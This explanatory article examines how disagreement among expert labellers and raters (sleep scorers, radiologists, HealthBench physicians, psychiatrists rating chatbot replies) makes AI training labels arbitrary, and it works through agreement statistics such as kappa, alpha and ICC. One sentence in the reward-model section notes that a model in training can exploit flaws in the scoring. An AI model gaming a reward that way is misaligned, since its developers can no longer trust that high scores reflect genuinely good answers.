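# Disagreement among the experts who label and train AI systems, and the arbitrary outputs it produces

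## What experts supply to an AI system and why they disagree

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems for medicine, law and finance learn their task from qualified people. Radiologists mark the bleeding on brain scans, lawyers write down what a sound legal answer must include, and a training program adjusts the system until its outputs fit what these experts supplied. Experts often disagree, although this method relies on them to give the right answer, or at least the same one. Two specialists with similar training can reach different conclusions about the same scan, and the system then learns from whichever of them the developer happened to ask. An *arbitrary output* is one that would have been different if other, equally qualified experts had done the work. Physicians, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have written about the problem, usually under separate names such as label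 noise, inter-rater variability or human label variation.

### Four kinds of expert input

The simplest input is a *label*, which is the answer, class or score an expert gives to one case. "Bleeding present" is a label, and so is a severity grade from A to E. Developers train a system on part of a labelled collection and test it on the rest. The answers they treat as correct for both are called the *ground truth*, whether or not they are true. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues that assuming one correct answer per case makes sense for deciding whether an image contains a bird, but often makes no sense for deciding whether a comment is toxic.

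A system that writes free text has no short list of classes to choose from, so experts rate its answers or say which of two they prefer. No panel could read all the answers a model produces during training, so developers use the experts' ratings to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives new answers a score that is high for the sort of answer the experts liked. Reinforcement learning then makes the first model more likely to write the kinds of answer that score highly. *LexReward* (2026), a paper on legal language models, describes reward models built on overall preferences as the start of this line of work, followed by finer ratings of error types and text passages. A single score does not show why an answer was rated high or low, and a model in training can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable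 Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) cites that weakness as a reason to base rewards on explicit criteria.

Experts can also write *rules*, which are instructions for the system ranging from if-then statements to broad principles. A conventional program contains the rule itself, and the computer applies it every time. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, contrasts this with machine learning, where the programmer supplies examples and the computer derives its own rules from them. Written rules have returned with language models. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of principles, and its judgments replace human labels.

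A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form, a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s measures how far the answer meets one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set for which 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,100 questions, with weights from −10 to 10. Suppose a tax lawyer gives a weight of 9 to citing the correct statute, 3 to stating the filing deadline, and −6 to discussing an irrelevant tax provision. An answer that cites the right statute, omits the deadline and discusses the irrelevant provision scores 9 − 6 = 3 out of a possible 12. A colleague who considered the digression almost harmless and weighted it −1 would score the same answer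 8.

Writing good criteria takes a lot of expert work. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations for testing language models, required 262 physicians and 48,562 handwritten criteria, an effort that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes as impossible to replicate. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment firm Vanguard, used a less labor-intensive method. Subject-matter experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, which a language model applied throughout training on some 79,000 questions, alongside an automatic measure of search quality. Before training, the team checked the rubric against the experts' grades, which could reveal whether it misrepresented their judgments but not whether those judgments were unusual among experts.

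### One case, from expert to model

Sleep medicine is a good example of how expert judgments reach a model, because several groups of experts have scored the same recordings. An overnight sleep study records brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone. Scorers divide the recording into 30-second epochs and assign each epoch one of five stages: wake, the lighter stages N1 and N2, deep sleep (N3), or rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* (Anderer, Ross and colleagues, 2023) shows one epoch from a 76-year-old man with sleep apnoea who was just falling asleep. Of the twelve experts who scored it independently, seven chose N2, four chose N1 and one chose wake.

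The guideline affects the labels before anyone looks at the signals. The scoring manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine requires one sleep stage per epoch, even when the evidence is mixed. An expert who thinks the epoch is 60% N2 and 40% N1 must write N2, and the data doesn't record the expert's doubt.

Many projects assign each case to only one expert. Salari and Kshirsagar (2026) acknowledge in *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* that Sleep-EDF, a public collection often used to train sleep-staging models, has a single expert's label per epoch. In the brain-imaging study *MR-CT multi-atlas registration guided by fully automated brain structure segmentation with CNNs*, three radiologists with between three months and 12 years of experience each outlined a random share of the scans, and a senior colleague then reviewed them all. If the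 man's sleep epoch had gone to one of the twelve scorers at random, its label would have been N2 with probability 7/12 (58%), N1 with 4/12 (33%) and wake with 1/12 (8%).

Using a panel of three experts instead of one raises the chance of N2 only a little. Of the 220 possible panels that could be drawn from the twelve experts, 140 would choose N2 by majority vote, 52 would choose N1, and 28 would tie because the three experts give three different answers. To break such ties, *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023) used an "arbitrarily chosen" order of preference: wake, N1, N2, N3, REM. Under that order, all 28 tied panels would label the epoch wake, although only one of the twelve experts chose wake.

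Other projects have a senior expert settle disagreements. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of eye screening in Liberia, two optometrists graded each set of photographs, and a senior retina specialist decided every case on which they differed. The reference answer in those cases is therefore one person's opinion.

The model receives the sleep recording labeled N2, with no indication that five of the twelve experts chose another stage. Training adjusts the model until N2 becomes its likely answer to similar signals. The experts' choices add up over a night. In Anderer and colleagues' data, the same man's time in N1 ranged from 23.5 to 134 minutes, depending on the scorer.

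### How teams commission expert labels

Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 members of Google Health teams that build AI for medical images. An engineer and a clinical specialist usually drafted the task and its guidelines together, and the guidelines ran from two to 87 pages. A few trusted experts then tried the task on sample cases. Several teams measured how often these experts agreed, discussed the cases with the most disagreement with them, rewrote the guidelines and repeated the pilot. One interviewee's team repeated this until agreement passed a preset threshold. The wider group of labellers took a test on cases with known answers before they started.

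Past problems prompted the pilots. One pathology team discovered after collecting its data that half of its experts had read a question one way and half another, which made at least half of the data useless. Wording can also bias the answers. A radiology specialist warned against asking experts how confident they are that a condition may be present. The specialist said it is better to ask whether the condition can be ruled out if the aim is to miss as few cases as possible.

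Doctors differ in how much evidence they need before they call a disease present. The guideline makes their labels more consistent by replacing their various cut-offs with one. High agreement afterwards shows that the labellers follow the guideline, but it is not evidence that the cut-off is in the right place.

### Four sources of inconsistency

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), a study conducted with intensive-care consultants, sorts the causes of inconsistent labels into four groups.

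Experts can disagree because they have too little information or unclear instructions. The people who labelled a public set of more than 25,000 brain scans had no medical histories, patient ages or earlier scans, according to *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification*. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined physicians' judgments of whether a model's answer met a criterion. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty left the odds unchanged. But the missing information explained only about 3% of the variance, so fuller case files would reduce disagreement less than the odds suggest.

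Labellers can disagree because some have *too little expertise*, but credentials are a poor guide to who has enough. Some of the Google Health projects used trainees as labellers, yet the best performer on a glaucoma project was an optometrist, not a glaucoma specialist. A clinician on the team explained that specialists tend to rely on their gut and disregard the guidelines.

A slip is a lapse from an expert's own standard. *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* mentions two typical slips in labeling brain scans: skipping a slice that shows bleeding and ticking the wrong subtype. That project had too many scans for a second reader to check them all.

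*Differences of judgement.* Careful, well-informed experts can still disagree about borderline cases. A doctor who screens for disease may call a borderline image positive to avoid missing disease, while a specialist who treats advanced disease may call it negative to spare the patient a needless intervention.

The list has no obvious place for motive. One Google Health labeller rushed through the images and marked nearly all of them healthy. Because disease was rare in the set, the labeller's overall accuracy looked passable, and the team found the problem only when it checked how many diseased cases the labeller had caught, which was almost none. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) summarises an older classification that accounts for motive better. The classification groups incompetence, venality and ideology as personal causes, and separates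 them from missing information and from experts' use of different definitions of the problem.

### Errors and legitimate differences

Some conflicting labels are wrong. In *Variability between human experts and artificial intelligence in identification of anatomical structures*, a study of ultrasound images for regional anaesthesia, at least two experts marked completely separate areas for the same structure, even for structures as clear as the axillary artery. The study suggests that an expert may have marked the axillary vein instead. If so, that label is an error the expert would withdraw on a second look, because anatomists agree on which vessel is which.

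By contrast, the experts who split between N1 and N2 on the sleep epoch were applying the same manual to signals that fit neither stage cleanly, and most of them might well keep their labels after a second look. Plank reserves the term *human label variation* for plausible differences of this kind, and avoids "disagreement" because the word implies that only one side can be right. In a spreadsheet, the vein and the N1 vote look alike because each is a label that doesn't match the others. Plank lists telling them apart as one of the field's open challenges.

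### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gave a widely read account of variation between experts in the 2021 book *Noise*. It rests on an equation that Kahneman, in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, calls trivial and yet extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose radiologists A and B each measure two tumours, and surgery later shows that both tumours were 20 mm wide.

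| | Tumour 1 | Tumour 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 24 mm | 20 mm | 22 mm |
| Radiologist B | 22 mm | 26 mm | 24 mm |
| Average | 23 mm | 23 mm | 23 mm |

The errors are 4, 0, 2 and 6 mm. Their average is 3, so bias² is 9. The mean of their squares is (16 + 0 + 4 + 36) / 4 = 14, which leaves 14 − 9 = 5 for noise². Calculating noise² directly gives the same result, since the measurements lie 1, 3, 1 and 3 mm from the overall average of 23, and the mean of the squares of those distances is 5.

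Noise has two parts, *level noise* and *pattern noise*. Level noise is the difference in the experts' general tendencies. B generally measures larger than A, and each radiologist's average lies 1 mm from the joint average, which contributes 1² = 1 to the noise. The other 4 is pattern noise, which comes from how each expert responds to particular cases. A thinks the first tumour is larger and B thinks the second is. After we allow for their general tendencies, each measurement is still 2 mm off, and 2² = 4.

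Some pattern noise reflects an expert's lasting habits. The rest is *occasion noise*, which is variation in the same expert's judgments. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Only repeat readings by the same expert can reveal occasion noise, and most labelling projects have none.

The equation needs a true value. Surgery can supply one for a tumour, but nothing comparable exists for the sleep epoch, so we can measure the noise in its labels but not the bias. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* raises a deeper objection, that the book defines noise as unwanted variation without asking which variation is unwanted. The definition doesn't explain why a lenient judge should be called noisy and an average one should not. This objection applies strongly to labels,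 because counting the four N1 votes as noise assumes that the epoch had a single correct answer.

Borgohain and Mariathas applied the scheme to 60,896 physician judgements from HealthBench. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in whether a criterion counted as met, so level noise was small. They attribute the remainder, 81.8% of the variance, to pattern noise and occasion noise together. This overstates the noise, because their model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the individual case, so the remainder also contains real differences in quality between the answers.

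### How often experts disagree

Salari and Kshirsagar cite earlier studies that found 72 to 82% agreement between experienced sleep scorers. Nikkonen and colleagues compared ten scorers from seven sleep centres. Pairs of them gave an epoch the same stage 79.1% of the time, but only 51.3% of the time for epochs that the majority called N1. All ten agreed on 48% of epochs. Unanimity becomes rarer as panels grow, and Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022) found it in only 32% of epochs with 12 scorers (*Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*).

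Disagreement is similarly common outside sleep medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a concordance of 75.3% among pathologists reading breast biopsies, falling to 48% for borderline abnormalities. In HealthBench, physicians split on 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only two graders. Agreement can be higher when the task is easier. In PRBench, experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria, but the second expert only had to agree or disagree with each item on a colleague's finished list, which is much easier than independently producing the same list. All of these figures are raw percentages, so they include some matches that would occur even if the experts guessed.

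## Measuring disagreement and telling random from systematic differences

Raw percentage agreement includes matches that happen by chance, and it doesn't show whether the mismatches follow a pattern. Most projects report statistics that correct only for chance matches and so don't distinguish random disagreement from systematic disagreement. Random disagreement has no stable direction and tends to cancel out when many judgements are averaged. Systematic disagreement recurs in the same direction, or on the same kind of case, because the experts apply different standards.

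### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa (κ) is the usual measure for two experts who label the same cases:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the two labelers gave the same label. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

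Suppose doctors A and B each check 100 scans for bleeding. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to 30, so observed agreement (Pₒ) is 0.70. If only A says yes to 15 of the other 30 scans and only B says yes to the remaining 15, each doctor says yes to 55 scans. Chance agreement is then 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505, and kappa is 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39. If instead A says yes and B says no to all 30, A says yes to 70 scans and B to 40. Chance agreement falls to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, and kappa rises to 0.24 / 0.54, or about 0.44.

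| | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Pₒ | Pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 40 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.39 |
| All one way | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Kappa is higher in the second row, where A needs less evidence than B to call a scan positive. When two experts say yes at very different rates, chance would produce fewer matches, so the same 70 matches give a higher kappa. In a similar pair of examples from Shankar and Bangdiwala's *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014), two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.17 when the 40 disagreements split evenly but 0.24 when they split 35 to 5. A reader who sees only kappa can't tell whether the disagreements were evenly split or mostly in one direction.

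Kappa also depends on how common each label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of two veterinary eye specialists who examined dogs and recommended for or against breeding. For the left eyes, they gave the same answer 53 times out of 60 (88%), yet kappa was 0.18. Both said "yes" 52 times and both said "no" once. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the 53 matches were split almost equally between the two answers, kappa rose to 0.77.

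They advise reporting a few simple figures beside kappa. One is agreement calculated separately for each label, which was 94% for "yes" and only 22% for "no" in the left eyes. Another is the bias index, which is the difference between the counts of the two kinds of mismatch, divided by the number of cases. In the example of the 100 scans, it is 0 for the even split and 0.30 for the one-way split, so it shows the direction of the disagreement, which kappa leaves out.

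### Larger panels, missing labels and graded scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two experts. For each case, it uses the proportion of expert pairs who chose the same label. Of the twelve scorers of the sleep epoch described earlier, seven chose N2, four chose N1 and one chose wake, so the proportion is (7 × 6 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (12 × 11), or 41%. The average over all cases replaces Pₒ in the formula, and Pₑ is calculated from the overall share of each label. Different people may label different cases, but every case needs the same number of labels. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends Krippendorff's alpha when labels are missing or the classes have an order.

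Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels of the same case, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. The analyst chooses how much each mismatch counts. If the analyst uses squared distance on a five-step severity scale, confusing the first and last steps counts sixteen times as much as confusing neighbouring steps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, classes using plain kappa on an ordered scale as an error, because plain kappa counts both mismatches equally. For unordered classes, *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes Fleiss' kappa and alpha as the most flexible measures available.

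*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide for language researchers, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two experts label every case with unordered classes, but this is only roughly right. In the example of the 100 scans, alpha is about 0.40 for both splits, because chance agreement is calculated from the two doctors' pooled labels, and 55% of those are positive in both splits. Fleiss' kappa also uses pooled labels and is 0.39 both times. Neither statistic rises when the disagreement runs all one way, but neither can be used to detect this.

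For numerical ratings, researchers generally use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the cases. It has several versions, and two of them matter here:

absolute agreement = V(case) / [V(case) + V(rater) + V(rest)]

consistency = V(case) / [V(case) + V(rest)]

V stands for variance, and V(rater) is the variance between the raters' average scores. Suppose one rater gives three answers 5, 4 and 3 points, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2. Both rank the answers identically, but the second rater always scores one point lower. The estimated variances are 1 between answers, 0.5 between raters and 0 for the remaining variation. Absolute agreement is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.67, while consistency is 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating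 both, since a consistency value above the agreement value is a sign that some raters score systematically higher than others.

### Published values

The values below come from two veterinary examiners, from physicians and other clinicians, and from two recent studies of AI in mental health. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), psychologists and therapists rated how safely chatbots handled simulated users, some of them at risk of suicide. In Jafari, Rust and colleagues' *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), psychiatrists rated AI responses to people describing mental health problems.

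| Experts and task | Statistic | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary eye specialists, breeding advice from left eyes | Cohen's κ | 0.18 | Kowalska and colleagues |
| The same specialists, right eyes | Cohen's κ | 0.91 | Kowalska and colleagues |
| Clinicians diagnosing major depression | κ | 0.28 | cited by Borgohain and Mariathas |
| Clinicians rating medical answers from language models | ICC | 0.43 | cited by Borgohain and Mariathas |
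| Psychologists and therapists rating chatbot safety | α | 0.77 | Bentley and colleagues |
| Psychiatrists rating AI responses on eight factors | ICC | 0.087 to 0.295 | Jafari and colleagues |

The rows use different statistics, scales and mixes of cases, so they can't be used to rank the professions. The two veterinary values come from the same people doing the same task on the same dogs. The table omits law and finance because the 93.9% agreement among PRBench's experts is a raw percentage.

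By convention, researchers commonly treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor and an alpha below 0.67 as too weak to support conclusions. These cut-offs have no deeper justification, and the labels vary between scales. The left-eye kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on one popular scale and "poor" on two others. Its 95% confidence interval, from −0.02 to 0.38, is more informative because it shows how imprecise an estimate from 60 dogs is.

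### Finding disagreement that recurs

A confusion matrix counts every combination of labels that two experts gave. The middle columns of the table for the 100 scans show the two kinds of mismatch, and McNemar's test checks whether one kind is systematically more common. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. If there were no systematic difference, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. When all 30 disagreements go the same way, the result is 30² / 30 = 30, which is very strong evidence of a systematic difference. In the left eyes of the dogs, one examiner was more lenient in six of the seven disagreements, which gives 5² / 7 = 3.57, just below the threshold.

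Disagreement can be systematic even when it splits evenly. Doctor A might say yes to all the faint fresh bleeds and doctor B to all the old ones, 15 of each, and the matrix would look balanced. Finding the pattern requires sorting the disputed scans by type. The size of a mismatch can also mislead. Among Bentley and colleagues' clinicians, the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst, at 27.5% of all disagreements. Under their scoring guide, a chatbot gets the worst rating for a single harmful behaviour, so two clinicians who differ over one detail can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

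Comparing each expert's mean rating shows who is generally lenient or severe, provided the experts rated the same cases or received them at random. The size of these differences varies greatly between projects. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language models for second-language teaching, differences in severity between the practitioners accounted for 27 to 33% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.4% for the physicians in HealthBench. Comparing means can also miss large differences, because an expert who is strict about one thing and lenient about another may have an average score overall.

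Showing an expert the same case twice can reveal occasion noise, which is inconsistency in that expert's own judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. Agreement between different pathologists on such cases was 48% in the study mentioned earlier. The comparisons differ in design, but they suggest that individual pathologists' inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement on atypia.

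Bentley and colleagues had four language models apply the clinicians' scoring guide, with each model rating the conversations five times. Each model's runs agreed with one another at alphas of 0.92 to 0.98, but alpha across the four models was only 0.78. Since the models hardly varied from one run to the next, most of the disagreement between them must come from stable differences in how they apply the guide.

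A trained model can also help find bad labels. Gitau, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling*, trained a model to sort images of white blood cells into 13 types and collected the 1,789 training and validation images where its answer differed from the label. Expert haematologists judged the label wrong in 975 (54.5%) and the model wrong in 624 (34.9%). In the other 190 (10.6%), they considered both answers defensible.

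The label errors ran mostly in particular directions. Reviewers judged many cells labelled as ordinary lymphocytes to be variant lymphocytes or blasts (immature cells that can indicate leukaemia). When a cell was labelled a blast and the model predicted a lymphocyte, the model was wrong more often than the label. This suggests that the original labellers tended to choose the ordinary class, though carelessness with rare types could produce a similar pattern. The paper does not report how many reviewers there were or whether they knew which answer was the model's, which might have biased them.

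Checking only the conflicts would have missed many errors. The haematologists also examined 1,954 training images on which model and label agreed, and judged 8.0% of those labels wrong and another 6.4% ambiguous. Because a model learns from the labels, it is likely to repeat the labellers' consistent mistakes without raising a conflict. Conflict review is therefore better at finding labels that depart from a dataset's usual pattern than at finding errors in the pattern itself. Statistical models can also estimate each expert's reliability from overlapping labels, but they belong with the methods for combining labels.

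### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

Jafari and colleagues tested whether expert ratings are consistent enough to train and evaluate AI systems. They wrote prompts in the voice of people with conditions such as depression, psychosis, addiction and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four language models produced 90 responses each. The raters were three certified psychiatrists, called A, B and C in the study, with four, 13 and eight years of clinical experience. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice examples. Then, without knowing which model had written each response, each psychiatrist rated all 360 on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), for a total of 8,640 ratings.

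| Factor | Mean A | Mean B | Mean C | ICC | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
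| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

All eight absolute-agreement ICCs fall below the conventional minimum of 0.40. The ICC for all factors together is 0.269, so about 27% of the variance reflects differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises it to 0.525. A panel would need nine such psychiatrists to reach 0.75 overall and 32 to reach it on boundaries, according to the standard formula for averaged ratings.

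The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some conditions than others. The average distance of a rating from the mean of the three was 0.602 points for responses to hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that experts agreed least where safety matters most. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Disagreement also varied with the model that wrote the responses. In ratings of boundaries, the average distance was 0.921 points for GPT-5's responses and 0.758 for Grok-4's, so a reliability figure from one model's answers may not hold for another's.

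The clearest one-way difference was on boundaries, the factor for how well a response explains the AI's limits and refers the user to professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. C also gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4 (96%), but this adds little information because C's overall rate was already so high.

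The negative alpha on boundaries could come from a constant gap between raters, although Jafari and colleagues interpret it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. If two raters always gave 4 and a third always gave 2, two of the three pairs would disagree on every response. Pairs of ratings drawn at random from the whole collection would match more often, because some would come from the same rater. Alpha would then be about −0.5, even though no rater was reacting against the others.

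In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different priority. A first asked of every response, "could this hurt someone?" B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the user close the chat. C stressed cultural context. On boundaries, C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not present itself as therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that an average of the three ratings does not represent any psychiatrist's clinical judgement.

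The interviews explain the ratings on boundaries well, but the explanation of C's ratings as a whole is weaker. The paper takes C's harm scores, which were the highest, to mean that C saw more potential for harm than the others did. But the rubric in its appendix gives 5 points to a response with no foreseeable harm. By that rubric, C saw the least potential for harm of the three raters, while marking the responses down for empathy and disclaimers. That combination is possible, but it doesn't fit the account of C as a psychiatrist who was strict about everything.

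### Could more calibration have helped?

Jafari and colleagues argue that better calibration could not resolve this disagreement. They point out that reliability remained poor after the 90-minute session, that the interviews showed differences of principle, and that discussion can't uncover a correct answer if none exists. As psychiatrist B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." They also warn that long discussion might measure how well a group conforms rather than what its members think independently.

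A single session is weak evidence for such a strong claim. The study did not measure agreement before the session and had no comparison group without one, so it can't show how much the 90-minute session changed agreement, let alone what a second or third would add. The paper's limitations section acknowledges that further calibration might address some of the differences.

The wording of the rubric is another reason for doubt. On boundaries, a score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a referral where warranted. A response that refers the user to a doctor, diagnoses nothing and doesn't mention that it comes from an AI fits neither description. C seems to have scored such responses on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. Adding a sentence on whether a response must disclose that it comes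 from an AI might have removed much of the gap between their scores, though A and C might still have disagreed about whether that rule was right.

The studies at the mental health company Spring Health, which produced the alpha of 0.77, offer a partial test. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early round in which 15 clinicians rated chatbot conversations with limited training and an early scoring guide. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time. For the later study, the team revised the guide, broke it down into a form with 30 specific items, and trained and calibrated six clinicians, who received general feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Pairs then differed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%.

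The later guide also covers the question A and C disagreed on. Under it, a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is an AI gets the middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm".

The improvement can't all be credited to calibration, because the clinicians, conversations, guide and rating categories changed between the rounds. All six raters in the later round worked for the same employer, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared training and risk policies may have inflated their agreement. Still, the result shows that experienced clinicians can agree well on responses to suicide risk when they use a detailed form that lists what to look for. The claim that calibration could not help therefore goes beyond the evidence. The warning about conformity is sounder, because agreement on a form or any other guideline doesn't prove that its standards are right.

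### Would correcting the means repair the ratings?

If C is just a harsher marker, an analyst could use an easier remedy and subtract each psychiatrist's mean on each factor from his or her ratings on that factor. A single correction for all factors would make things worse, because C's ratings were lower than the others' on boundaries and empathy but higher on both harm factors.

Correcting for the differences in means would reduce disagreement on active listening only slightly. The three means lie within 0.40 points of one another, and the variance between them is about 0.04. If the total variance of the ratings were 0.5, which is plausible for a five-point scale, the correction would raise the ICC from 0.295 to about 0.32. Most of the disagreement on this factor is about which responses show good listening, and correcting the means would not resolve it.

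On boundaries, the correction would remove a gap of 1.69 points and might raise the coefficient considerably. But C gave 332 responses the same score, so they would still be tied after the subtraction, and no calculation could recover which of them C would have thought better. The correction also treats C's severity as a habit to remove, but C had a reason for it. If chatbots should identify themselves and almost none of these did, the low mean was C's main finding.

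The intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) that Jafari and colleagues report all count differences in raters' severity as disagreement. Consistency ICCs ignore these differences, so comparing the two would show how much of the disagreement comes from some raters giving lower scores on average than others. Anyone can calculate the consistency ICCs from the ratings, which the team has published.

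### The physicians of HealthBench

A much larger dataset seems to give a different result. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of yes-or-no labels from 186 HealthBench physicians, the criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance and the physician for 2.4%. Discarding the labels of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

The small share for the physician means that very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others in general. They still disagreed often, with two physicians differing on the same case about 22% of the time. Because 77% of all labels were "met", chance alone would produce 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% agreement. Kappa is therefore roughly (0.78 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or a little under 0.4, about the same as for the two doctors and their 100 scans.

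The remaining 81.8% of the variance is specific to the case, but it includes real differences in quality between the answers, which can be estimated from the published figures. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians differ. Here that is 0.11 of a total variance of 0.18, or about 61%. Physicians' general leniency accounts for 2.4 percentage points of that, so about 59 points of the remainder are disagreement. The other 23 or so are differences between cases that the physicians recognised in the same way.

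The disagreement was hard to predict. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or clearly bad answers and to split on middling ones, though this partly follows from how the analysis measured quality. No medical specialty stood out after correction for multiple comparisons. A model that predicted disagreement from simple features of the text, such as its length, scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Missing context and ambiguous wording were more clearly linked to disagreement, which occurred in 28.0% of such cases and about 13% of the others. The comparison is observational, so prompts with missing context may also have differed in other ways.

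Both studies can be right, because the 2.4% measures only general strictness, and a physician who is strict on some criteria and lenient on others adds little to it. Among the psychiatrists, for example, A and C differed by 1.69 points on boundaries but by 0.55 points across all factors, because C was more generous on harm. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for particular physicians on particular criteria, that term accounted for nearly 8% of the variance, about half of what had been attributed to the criterion and more than three times the share for general strictness. A dispute like the one over disclaimers would appear in this term.

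The scales differ too. HealthBench asked physicians for a yes or no on one narrow criterion, which leaves little room for personal habits in using a scale, while the psychiatrists rated broad qualities from 1 to 5. *L2-Bench*'s teaching practitioners also rated answers on a scale, and differences in severity mattered far more among them than among the physicians.

The number of experts also matters. With three raters, one unusual standard supplies a third of the data. Without C, the two remaining means on boundaries differ by only 0.28 points. The study therefore shows that a qualified psychiatrist can hold C's standard, but not how many do. Among 186 physicians, a handful with equally unusual standards would add little to the overall variance, even if they strongly affected the results for the cases they graded.

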